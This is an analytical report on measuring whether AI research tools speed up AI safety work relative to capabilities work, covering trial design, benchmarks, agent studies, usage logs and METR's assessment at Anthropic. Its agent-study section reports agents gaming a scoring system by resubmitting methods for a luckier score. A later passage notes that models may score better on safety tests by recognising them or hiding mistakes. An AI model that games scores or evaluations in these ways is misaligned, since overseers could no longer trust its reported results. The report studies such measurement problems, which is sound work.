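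The second control measures the effect of all AI on literature work, the third the effect of this agent on people who already have a chatbot, and the fourth the effect of an upgrade. The third is usually the right one for deciding whether to build or release a new tool. The simplest way to set it up is to ask participants beforehand which tools they use and let them keep those tools. The two fields may then have different controls, which is correct because the new tool adds less to capabilities researchers' work if they already have a better alternative.

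Annual trials that use the previous year's agent as the control can miss a large cumulative change. Suppose each year's new agent makes safety researchers 1.2 times as fast at literature work as the previous agent did, and capabilities researchers 1.15 times as fast. Each trial would find a ratio of safety speedup to capabilities speedup of about 1.04, which is too close to 1 for most trials to detect. After three years, the cumulative ratio would be about 1.14. Including a small group without AI in every trial would reveal the total change, for as long as people agree to be in that group.

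### What else can bias the comparison

Interviewees in July and August 2025 described problems that affect any trial of AI tools. Some of these problems could make results differ between safety and capabilities research.

The tool can change during the trial. One interviewee found that a model refused more requests after an update and that there was no way to return to the earlier version. Safety researchers are scarce, so a trial might take months longer to recruit them than to recruit capabilities researchers. If the company updated the agent in between, the two fields would have used different tools. Recruiting both fields at the same rate solves this problem. But a stricter filter could still block a safety researcher's questions about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its rules, while allowing questions about training efficiency. To prevent this, the experimenters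 need the developer to keep one version available until the trial ends, which is one of the interviewees' proposals.

People in the control group may cheat, or pick up ideas from colleagues who have the tool. METR found three cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings. The interviewees suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty after the trial, so participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. Safety researchers often know one another, so a striking summary could spread quickly through a small office. That would speed up the control group and make the tool look less useful to safety than it is.

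Participants also know whether they have the tool, and their expectations may affect how hard they work. Experimenters can't hide who has the tool from the participants, but they can hide it from the people who mark the answers. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is possible during real work. The preprint describes a comparison built into six medical reviews that were already under way. Claude extracted the data and a person checked it, while others extracted data in the traditional way. The people who settled disagreements didn't know which method had produced an answer.

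Differences in skill with AI are harder to deal with. One interviewee expected complete novices to gain little at first and more after six months of practice. If capabilities researchers have used deep-research agents for a year and safety researchers haven't, the results of a short trial will reflect a difference in practice that may soon disappear. Experimenters could train everyone first to measure how much the tool could help each field, or skip the training to measure how much it helps now. If they record each participant's experience with AI, they can roughly estimate both.

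### A trial that compares the two fields

To answer the question, a trial would compare work done with and without the tool, both by safety researchers and by capabilities researchers. The result would be the ratio of the two fields' speed-ups.

The safety and capabilities questions have to be comparable. Experts from both fields could write them in pairs, such as "Which methods detect lies by language models, and how accurate are they?" and "Which methods cut the cost of training, and by how much?" The two questions in a pair should have a similar number of relevant papers and require a similar amount of judgment. A pilot without the tool would show whether they take about equally long to answer. Setting the questions also stops people from withholding them, but the trial then doesn't include the questions researchers would have chosen.

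Each researcher answers eight questions in random order, four with the tool and four with whatever she normally uses. Every question appears equally often in both conditions, so an unusually hard one can't favour either. She forecasts her time for each question before she knows the condition, and the recorded time is her own working time, including checking. Any time limit should be generous. In the reproduction trial, five of the 25 sessions without AI hit the three-hour limit, and Nadgir and colleagues think the measured speed-up of 2.11 is therefore too low. If safety questions hit the limit more often than capabilities questions, the limit would reduce the measured safety speed-up more.

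Two experts in the relevant field then mark each answer without knowing how the researcher produced it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) similarly had two experts blindly score reviews by five AI tools on a topic with 102 known relevant articles. One tool cited all 18 of the most substantial articles, but only because it cited nearly everything, so experts should mark answers down for irrelevant papers as well as missing ones. Access also mattered a great deal, as no tool found more than half of the articles without university subscriptions. A trial should therefore give the agent the same access that the researchers would have at work.

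Experts may still recognise AI writing by its style. The client in the British experiment found the AI-assisted draft stilted. Instead of writing prose, researchers could fill in a form with their conclusion, evidence and confidence, which leaves little room for style.

Answers below a set standard could go back to the researcher, with the time she spends correcting them added to her total. This turns most differences in quality into differences in time. METR did something similar when it included the time developers spent on changes after a colleague had reviewed their code. The method can't catch errors that the markers miss, which are probably more common in safety research, where a wrong judgment is harder to detect.

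*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every uplift study test the AI by itself, as well as people with and without it. The paper is about whether AI helps people cause harm, but the same reasoning applies here. The extra condition would take little work, since experimenters would only need to run the agent on each question and have its unedited report graded alongside the researchers' answers. If the reports score as well as the researchers' answers in capabilities but worse in safety, then checking the agent's work matters more in safety.

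### How many people it would take

Comparing two speed-ups takes far more data than measuring one. Let σ be the standard deviation of the logarithm of task time within a group, and let δ be the logarithm of the ratio that the trial should be able to detect. With N tasks spread evenly over the four groups, each group's average has a variance of 4σ²/N. The comparison combines four averages, so its variance is 16σ²/N. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the standard error. This gives

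N = 16σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ²

Suppose σ is 0.8, so that about two-thirds of tasks take between 0.45 and 2.2 times as long as a typical one, and δ is 0.2, a ratio of 1.22. N is then about 2,000 independent tasks. Detecting an average speed-up of the same size across both fields combined would need only about 500, because that comparison has two groups instead of four, with twice as many tasks in each for the same total.

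The next table keeps the same σ and shows what a four-group trial could detect with as many tasks as some past trials had.

| Size | Tasks | Smallest ratio it would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| The reproduction trial | 50 | 3.55 |
| The median study in the interviews, with one task per person | 110 | 2.35 |
| METR's first trial | 246 | 1.77 |
| METR's second trial | 800 | 1.37 |
| The example above | 2,000 | 1.22 |
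| A trial for a ratio of 1.1 | 8,800 | 1.10 |

With 246 tasks, the trial would detect even a ratio of 1.5 only about half the time. METR's confidence interval for its first trial, from 2 to 39 percent, corresponds to a σ of about 0.62 after adjusting for forecasts of task difficulty. With the same adjustment and σ, this trial would need about 1,200 tasks instead of 2,000.

Two thousand tasks at one per person would require about 1,000 safety researchers, more than the estimated 600 in technical safety organisations. Having each person work both with and without the tool reduces this number a lot, because her general speed affects both sides equally and cancels out. Suppose half of the variance in log time comes from such differences between people, leaving 0.32 within each person. People also differ in how much the tool helps them, and this doesn't cancel. If the standard deviation of the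 logarithm of their speed-ups is 0.3, and each person does k tasks in each condition, the number of researchers needed per field is

n = 2(0.3² + 2 × 0.32/k)(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ²

| Tasks per person | Researchers per field | Tasks in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with or without the tool | 1,004 | 2,007 |
| 2 | 287 | 1,148 |
| 4 | 161 | 1,288 |
| 8 | 98 | 1,568 |
| 20 | 61 | 2,440 |

The trial needs at least 36 people per field, however many tasks each person does, because a smaller group may happen to include people whom the tool suits unusually well. Eight tasks each seems a reasonable compromise. The trial would then need about a sixth of the people in safety organisations, and recruitment would be easier if it included the many others who write safety papers. If each task takes two hours and the pay is METR's original $150 an hour, paying the participants would cost about $470,000, not including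 the cost of writing and marking the questions. The lower rate of $50 an hour would save two-thirds of that, but METR's experience suggests it would also drive away the people who value the tools most.

A trial that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that the tool is neutral. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to specify in advance which differences are too small to matter, then test whether the true difference falls within that range. They also recommend a 95 percent chance of detecting a harmful effect, because missing one is worse than raising a false alarm. The same argument could apply to a tool that might favour capabilities research, and would raise the number of tasks in the example from 2,000 to about 3,300.

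A trial may detect a difference that hardly matters to research as a whole. If the tool makes literature work three times faster in safety and 2.46 times faster in capabilities, the ratio is 1.22. But if both fields spend 20 percent of their time on literature, the overall uplifts are 1.154 and 1.135, and the differential effect is only 1.02. A difference in the share of time the two fields spend reading could easily have a larger effect, and measuring it requires time records instead of a trial.

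A trial is more valuable for finding errors, which don't show up in time records. If the tool raised the share of answers with a wrong conclusion from 10 to 20 percent in safety but left it at 10 percent in capabilities, about 1,350 independent answers would be enough to detect the difference. A trial with 98 researchers per field would collect 1,568 answers, but the margin is small because answers from the same person aren't fully independent.

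## Tests of the tools on safety and capabilities tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of marking the answers. Anyone with access to a tool can rerun a benchmark on it when a new model comes out, whereas a trial takes hundreds of hours of researchers' time. Several benchmarks now cover literature work, and they are the easiest way to find out whether a tool handles safety and capabilities literature equally well.

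### How literature benchmarks work

Some benchmarks rely on experts to write both the questions and the model answers. *OpenScholar* (2024), which introduced an early literature tool, had 16 scientists compare its answers with 108 that experts had written. Answers like these are expensive. ResearchQA avoids the cost by taking 21,400 questions, and most of the points a good answer should cover, from survey articles in 75 fields, as *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. A list of such points is called a rubric, and a language model usually checks the tool's report against it. Experts checked ResearchQA in only eight of the 75 fields, according to Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*

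Other benchmarks use a published paper's reference list as the answer key. *Inspire* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts with an influential computer-science paper and describes the problem it solved without revealing the solution. If the paper cut a model's memory use by storing numbers less precisely, the agent would read about the memory problem but not about precision. The agent can search only papers that appeared at least three months before the original. It submits up to ten papers and scores for those that the original paper built on.

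Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built their rubrics from Wikipedia in *DRBench Pro*. They followed links up to three steps from a starting article and turned each link into a point about how two subjects are related. This gave them 144 research questions and 44,102 points. A report gets no credit for partly covering a point.

Citations need to be marked separately, and this marking can be lenient. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instructs its marking model to accept a citation if the cited passage supports "some key points" of the sentence. A report could claim that a lie detector works on small and large models, cite a passage about small models only, and pass. Measures with similar names can also differ. Zhang and colleagues point out that "citation recall" in one well-known system is the share of sentences with citations that their sources support, so a report could score full marks while missing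 most of the literature.

Marking models are more reliable on specific points than on overall quality. Huang and colleagues found that their marking model agreed closely with people on whether a report covered a given point (a score of 0.893 out of 1). But according to *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts choosing between computer-science reports agreed with one another 55 percent of the time and with a marking model 52 percent of the time. Even a survey with a high mark for content may not help much in answering detailed questions. In a test that Zhang and colleagues describe, a deep-research agent's surveys scored 4.42 out of 5 for content, but a model that tried to answer detailed questions using only those surveys scored 1.97 out of 10.

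### What the best tools find and miss

Claude Opus 5 with web search had the highest overall coverage of the 16 agents in DRBench Pro, at 57 percent. Grok 4.5 scored 51 percent and OpenAI's o3 Deep Research 49 percent.

Finding particular papers is much harder. Ding and colleagues gave six models 476 problems, and the best of them, again Opus 5, found 21.5 percent of the earlier papers on average. It found at least one for 72 percent of the problems, and at least five for 7 percent of those with long enough answer keys. GPT-5.6 Sol found 12 percent of the papers on average. Most of the missed papers never appeared in the search results. More searching didn't necessarily help. Gemini 3.5 Flash made about 35 calls per problem, compared with 21 for Opus 5, and scored roughly half as well. Results were similar on *TaxoBench* (2026), which uses the papers that experts cited in surveys as its answer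 key. The best agent found 21 percent of them. In a later test, three newer agents found at most 25 percent, and the gain came mainly from listing more papers, which made their lists less precise.

These figures probably make the tools look worse than they are, because authors cite only some of the papers they could have cited. For one physics project, ChatGPT Pro 5.5 listed 44 papers, and only 4 of them were on the human expert's list. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) attributes the small overlap partly to the subjectivity of literature searches.

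A tool's access to articles can matter more than its model. In the atmospheric-science test with 102 known articles, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol found 42, ChatGPT Deep Research found 40, Claude Code with Opus 5 found 15, and Claude's web interface, also with Opus 5, found 7. Opus 5 had led on Wikipedia topics and computer-science problems but came last here. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* reports that the American Meteorological Society's site blocked Claude Code but allowed Codex. Until its users logged in, Claude Code found nothing from five of the seven publisher groups. A tool's rank in one field is a poor guide to its rank in another if the two fields publish in different places.

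### Invented and misread sources

Early chatbots often made up references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites a study in which 55 percent of GPT-3.5's citations and 18 percent of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked links that mostly 2025 models gave as sources. Depending on the model, 3 to 13 percent were missing from the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, and probably never existed. The rate was 10.7 percent for deep-research agents and 4.8 percent for ordinary models with web search. Google's agent accounts for the whole gap, since the rate for OpenAI's agent was 3.5 percent. When models could check links with a small program before answering, broken links fell below 1 percent.

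Newer agents seem to have largely stopped inventing sources, at least in one narrow test. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) had agents look for the papers behind a set of calcium-binding measurements. Five of them, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, invented no citations. But even the best agent missed about half of the references experts had collected. When extracting the measurements, Opus 4.8 matched the experts' data 40 percent of the time.

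A comparison between the fields should concentrate on missing papers and misread results, because they are harder to notice than dead links, which anyone can spot by clicking on them.

### Do any benchmarks separate the fields?

None of these benchmarks seems to give separate scores for safety and capabilities papers. Rao and colleagues report rates of broken links, whether invented or out of date, for 32 academic fields, ranging from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. They also found that rates can vary more within a field than between fields, so a gap between safety and capabilities research is quite possible, even though the two are much closer to each other than business and theology are.

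The benchmarks don't seem to cover alignment work posted on forums either. In Ding and colleagues' test, the answer key contains only papers on the preprint server arXiv. An agent that listed the forum post where an idea first appeared would use up one of its ten places and get no credit.

Someone could still get a rough comparison by sorting those 476 problems into safety and capabilities. If safety makes up about 8 percent of them, as it did of papers at the leading machine-learning conferences in 2026, there would be about 40 safety problems. That is only enough to detect a gap of about 21 percentage points or more between the two groups in how often the best agent finds at least one relevant paper.

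### A paired test

A purpose-built test could use matched pairs of safety and capabilities questions, as in the trial proposed earlier. Before anyone runs the tool, two experts on each question separately list the sources a good answer needs, including forum posts and company blogs. They mark the few without which a reader would reach the wrong conclusion. The tool then answers each question several times, since its reports vary from run to run. If it finds a good source that both experts missed, they add it to the list. The experts then score three things:

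- coverage, the share of listed sources in the report;
- accuracy, the share of the report's claims that the cited sources fully support;
- missed key papers, the number of marked sources that the report leaves out.

A single average of the three would hide important failures. For example, a report could cover 90 percent of the sources and still omit the one paper showing that the most popular method fails on larger models.

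An answer key that leaves out forum posts can hide a gap in a tool's coverage of safety research. In an invented example, a capabilities question and a safety question each have 20 sources in the answer key. The capabilities sources are all papers, and the tool finds 15 of them. For the safety question, it finds 9 of 12 papers and 2 of 8 forum posts. Its coverage is 75 percent for capabilities and 55 percent for safety. If the answer key included only papers, coverage would be 75 percent for both.

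The tool's search log would help explain the gap. If the six missing posts never appeared in its results, the tool needs to search more sites. If they appeared but the tool left them out, searching more sites wouldn't help, and the tool may be treating forum posts as unreliable. Ding and colleagues separate these two kinds of omission in their benchmark.

The test needs far fewer questions than a trial needs tasks. If the gap in coverage has a standard deviation of 25 points across pairs, 49 pairs give an 80 percent chance of detecting an average gap of 10 points, and 196 pairs give the same chance of detecting an average gap of 5.

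### Why equal difficulty is hard to arrange

Matching a safety question with a capabilities question that the tool answers equally well removes any difference between the fields, which is what the test is meant to measure.

Another way is to match safety and capabilities questions by how long people need to answer them without the tool. This works better, but it can hide the effect of scattered sources. If safety questions take longer because their sources are spread over forums and blogs, the experimenter will end up pairing broad capabilities questions with narrow safety ones. The tool may then do equally well on both, although it would do worse on a safety question as broad as the capabilities one. If the experimenter instead matches questions by the number of findings to report and the amount of judgment involved, the comparison still includes the effect of scatter. That seems right for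 a test of how well a tool works for each field as it is. A second set of pairs, with safety questions whose sources are all ordinary papers, would show how much of the gap is due to scatter.

Experts may also agree less in one field than in the other, which can make a tool's raw scores misleading. Suppose a second expert lists 50 percent of the first expert's sources in safety and 80 percent in capabilities, while the tool finds 40 percent and 60 percent. Relative to the second expert, the tool does slightly better in safety (80 percent of the expert's score, compared with 75 percent in capabilities), even though its raw score is much higher in capabilities. Experts should therefore make their lists separately, and the results should include how far they agree.

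Existing surveys also complicate these tests, because a tool that finds a recent survey can copy its reference list, which makes a large literature look easier to search than it is. Experimenters could choose only questions that no survey covers, but in capabilities research these may be unusually obscure.

### Agents that do alignment research

Two studies from 2026 tested AI agents on doing research, which involves much more than reading papers. The Anthropic study covered ten known alignment failures, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 first surveyed the literature, then five agents worked in parallel on a failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The system rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. The improvements largely held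 up when the team tested the best methods on a hidden benchmark, in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the researchers' best on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20 percent.

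The comparison favours the agents. They could try repeatedly, whereas the researchers submitted an idea and never saw its score. The agents' result is also inflated by luck because it is the best of about 150 scored methods. For these reasons, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, and it adds that researchers at leading companies might do better. The study also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but none of these attempts produced a reported result.

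In a side experiment, the team removed the initial literature survey from the work on flattery, and the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, so a good summary of earlier work may help an agent considerably with safety research. But each figure comes from one run, and in a similar comparison the complete system scored only 23.3 percent, so chance or small changes in the set-up may explain much of the drop. The survey may also have narrowed the search, since 98 percent of the methods for flattery followed one approach from the literature.

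Repeating this experiment on capabilities problems would allow a direct comparison between the fields, at least for agents. At about $4 an hour for each agent, a full run with five agents costs about $960 in model fees. Testing ten problems in each field, with and without the survey, would cost about $38,000, excluding training hardware and the repeat runs the experiment would need.

### Agents with unpublished research questions

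Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions that had no score to improve. The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. One, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other is about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was built to handle. For each question, an agent built on Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use, with separate credit for experiments. The papers' authors then graded its work.

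Both papers were rejected, with the one on personas scoring 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. Twelve of the study's collaborators had estimated the chance of at least a weak acceptance beforehand, and their median estimate was 30 percent. The agents handled the engineering well but dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

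The agents were better at reviewing literature than at doing research. Both authors were impressed by the literature reviews, and the agents' first ideas resembled their own. But the agents' finished papers engaged only shallowly with earlier work, citing 16 and 36 sources where the original papers cited 52 and 69. A literature benchmark might have given the reviews high scores without showing that the agents made little use of them.

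The study has limits, most of which Kirgis and colleagues discuss. It covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The core team includes people known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. A rerun of the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, so the failures probably aren't specific to one model or set of software. The persona question is closer to safety research than the tables question, but one paper of each kind can't show whether agents do better in either field.

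### Do scored tasks represent safety research?

Anthropic's list included deception and flattery because people had already built tests for them. The ten failures were therefore selected from the part of safety research that already has quick feedback. The fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues have no known answers to score against.

*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed AI systems for every stage of research and found them strongest on structured tasks that someone can check, and much weaker on work that requires novelty or scientific judgment. The two agent studies fit this pattern. But Kirgis and colleagues' questions were hard for reasons that also apply to open-ended capabilities research, so which field the tools help more depends on how much of each consists of work that someone can score.

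Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents do scorable work three times faster and other work 1.1 times faster in both fields. A benchmark made of scorable tasks would show no difference between the fields. If 30 percent of safety research and 70 percent of capabilities research is scorable, the uplift is 1.36 for safety and 1.98 for capabilities, and the differential effect is 0.69. If both shares are 50 percent, the differential effect is 1. Nobody seems to have measured these shares, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. Outside raters could estimate the shares by sorting a random sample of recent projects from each field.

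The shares may also change. According to the study of alignment failures, harder failures may appear only during work that lasts for days, which would slow each test and could make alignment progress more slowly than capabilities.

### From a score to an uplift

A tool can find more of the key papers on a safety question than on a capabilities question and still save less time in safety. In an invented example, a tool finds 15 of 20 key papers on a safety question and 12 of 20 on a matched capabilities question, but its safety report lists 40 sources and its capabilities report only 15. The researcher spends half an hour on the request and the report, four minutes checking each source and 15 minutes finding each missing paper. The review takes 4.4 hours in safety and 3.5 hours in capabilities, compared with six hours in both fields without the tool. The next table extends this example to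 the two fields as a whole, using the same reading shares (20 and 5 percent) and adoption rates (60 and 90 percent) as in earlier examples.

| Measure | Safety | Capabilities | Safety divided by capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key papers found, out of 20 | 15 | 12 | 1.25 |
| Times faster at the review | 1.36 | 1.71 | 0.79 |
| Uplift for a researcher who uses the tool | 1.056 | 1.021 | 1.03 |
| Average uplift across the field | 1.033 | 1.019 | 1.01 |

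The tool appears to help safety research more than capabilities research on the benchmark, but this reverses once checking time is counted. Including how much each group reads gives safety the advantage again, and higher adoption in capabilities then removes more than half of that advantage.

The example also favors the tool because it assumes that the researcher knows when she has found all 20 papers. In practice she doesn't, so she may repeat much of the search, which loses most of the time saved, or accept the gaps, which saves time but makes the review worse. Better coverage helps her stop searching only if she has reason to trust it, so it matters whether a tool reports what it couldn't reach. In the atmospheric-science test, a publisher had blocked the tool, and a user who didn't know this could easily have concluded that few papers existed on the topic.

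The table also counts every hour saved as an hour of ordinary work, although people may spend some of that time on Cadillac tasks that are worth much less.

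## Usage data and company records

Experimenters choose the questions used in trials and benchmarks, whereas the companies that run research-synthesis tools hold records of the questions researchers actually ask. AI companies also keep records of their own research. Either kind of record could help show whether safety or capabilities research gains more, but few of these records are public.

### What a usage log can show

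Suppose a safety researcher asks a deep-research agent which methods detect lies by language models. The company that runs the agent can log her account, the time, her request, the agent's searches and what she did next, such as opening 6 of the 30 cited papers and asking a follow-up question. After a year, the company can see from the log how often she returned and whether she used the agent mostly at the start of projects. With the same records for everyone in safety and capabilities research, an analyst could count users and requests instead of relying on what people remember.

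Usage logs measure adoption and amount of use but not uplift, because they don't record how long the work would have taken without the tool. Heavy use is also ambiguous, since someone who sends 12 requests in an afternoon may be working through 12 questions or rewording one that the tool keeps answering badly. If the tool misses forum posts, safety researchers could send more requests than capabilities researchers and gain less from them. Analysts can partly distinguish rewording from separate questions, because a string of near-identical requests within a few minutes usually means something went wrong.

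### Sorting requests by field

No company could have its staff read millions of private requests, so a language model would have to sort them. The analyst defines safety research and capabilities research, two people label a sample of requests, and the model labels the same sample. If the model agrees with the people about as often as the two people agree with each other, it labels the rest, and the company publishes only the counts.

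Because safety requests are rare, a model that labels requests by topic can badly miscount them even if it is usually right. Suppose 2 percent of requests about AI research concern safety, and the model labels 95 percent of both safety and other requests correctly. Out of 100,000 requests, it would correctly label 1,900 of the 2,000 safety requests and wrongly label 4,900 of the others as safety. Only 28 percent of the 6,800 requests labeled as safety would actually be about safety. If the number of safety requests doubled and nothing else changed, the number labeled as safety would rise by only 28 percent.

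An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the labelled share, then dividing by the difference between the rates at which the model applies the label to safety requests and to other requests. Here, (6.8 − 5) / (95 − 5) gives the true 2 percent. But if the false-alarm rate were really 4 percent and the analyst still assumed 5, the estimate would be 0.9 percent. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 hand-checked requests unrelated to safety.

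An analyst can't identify the field from some requests, like the earlier one about oddly phrased instructions, and would have to look at who is asking. A company can do this for its own staff, as Anthropic did when it broke down its Claude Code sessions by team. It can't easily do so for a doctoral student with a personal subscription, although her other requests that week might hint at her field.

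No company that runs a general chatbot or scholarly search tool seems to have published figures that separate safety requests from capabilities requests. Privacy is one good reason for caution about publishing them. The 600 people in technical safety work at about 70 organisations, an average of fewer than nine each, so a count of one organisation's requests on one topic could reveal its next project. A company could avoid this by publishing only the growth in requests per user for each field as a whole, which is also the most useful figure for comparing the two fields.

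### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Far more is known about how AI speeds up research at Anthropic. In May 2026, METR complained that the company's case for low risk overlooked a large acceleration of research before full automation, and urged it to report evidence besides its staff survey. On 5 November, METR published a much closer examination, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

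METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people and adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The newsletter thezvi reprints METR's summary of the data it saw:

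- benchmark scores for released and unreleased models;
- records of training efficiency and computing power;
- headcount, and which staff were behind which advances;
- lines of code for the whole company and for some research teams;
- spending on AI agents over time;
- internal documents on research that AI did autonomously;
- surveys of self-reported uplift by team.

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff on agreed subjects, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. Anthropic provided most of what METR requested and withheld a few items.

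The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR plotted each model's score against time and compared the slope before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so models improved about as much in the past year as in the previous two. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the plot includes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October but had not released. Infobae notes that Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model had given a ratio of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it covers newer models.

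The estimate also depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative choices, and 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Overall, METR judged that the pace was about twice the earlier one, but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

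Attributing the acceleration to AI took more judgment. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't account for how long it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. METR considers the 80 percent estimate very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

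### The twelvefold polls

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, The Indian Express reports. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. If labour really were 12 times as productive and computing power were unchanged, the formula Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt implies that research would go 12^0.55, or about 3.9, times faster. That is roughly twice the acceleration METR found, and outside the range it would find unsurprising. The formula could be wrong for Anthropic, but chat poll answers given in a few seconds seem more likely to be wrong.

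The doubling between the two polls is more informative than the level in either one, because exaggeration by the same factor in both polls would cancel out. But the respondents probably changed too, and people with access to the newest internal model may do the kind of work it helps with most.

### Is there a figure for safety teams?

The last item on METR's list, surveys of uplift broken down by team, comes closest to directly measuring the difference between the two fields. Chan and colleagues had urged companies to track that difference eight months earlier, and Anthropic evidently collects at least a rough version of the data. No figure for a safety team seems to be public. METR's study was about the growth of capabilities, so the breakdown by team wasn't central to it.

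The team figures are still self-reported and cover AI of every kind, but they would be better than any comparison pieced together from separate surveys. The main difficulty would be deciding which teams count as safety teams. A post-training team, for example, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant, works on both instruction-following and refusing dangerous requests.

### Capabilities have an index and safety doesn't

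A company can describe the pace of its capabilities research with one number, though there is competition over which number to use. Safety research has no agreed counterpart. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pre-training has improved over time and proposed it as a way to track the industry's pace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

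An index of this kind works because benchmark scores tend to rise together, so one scale can summarise them without losing much. Safety test scores may not rise together. For example, a model might get better at refusing jailbreaks but also at hiding its mistakes. Scores can also rise because models have become better at recognising tests. In addition, a safeguard that worked on last year's model has to be stronger to work equally well on a model with more ways round it.

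Records from the two fields can measure different things. Suppose a company's capabilities index is rising 1.9 times as fast as before and its safety staff say they work twice as fast. Dividing 2 by 1.9 gives 1.05, which suggests a small advantage for safety, but this compares how productive people feel with how quickly finished models improve, a rate slowed by limited computing power. By the same borrowed formula, the capabilities researchers might need to work about 3.2 times as fast to produce that 1.9, which would make the ratio 0.62. Until someone builds a credible safety index, a fair comparison has to use the same kind of record for both fields, such as hours, code or answers to one survey question.

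A recent Anthropic policy offers a small opportunity for such a comparison. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, so safety researchers get each such model two weeks early, and Anthropic has to decide which projects qualify. An analyst with access to the company's data could compare how much the safety teams' work changes when the model arrives with how much the capabilities teams' work changes two weeks later.

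Two weeks is short, and capabilities teams might put off suitable tasks until the ban ends, which would exaggerate their gain. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone draws the line between the two kinds of work and that outsiders can't audit it. The line is also a problem for measurement, because anyone with a borderline project has a reason to call it safety research during the ban. The labels would therefore be least reliable in the two weeks when the comparison depends on them.

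The head start from the rule has very little effect. In the earlier example of a tool that gives both fields an uplift of 1.154, a single 14-day lead would add about 0.2 percent to the safety work finished by the time the dangerous level arrives.

### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that material had been redacted and which conclusions relied on it. Readers of the public version have to trust METR's judgment more than METR would like, though seeing the redacted evidence might not have settled matters, since much of it had several plausible interpretations.

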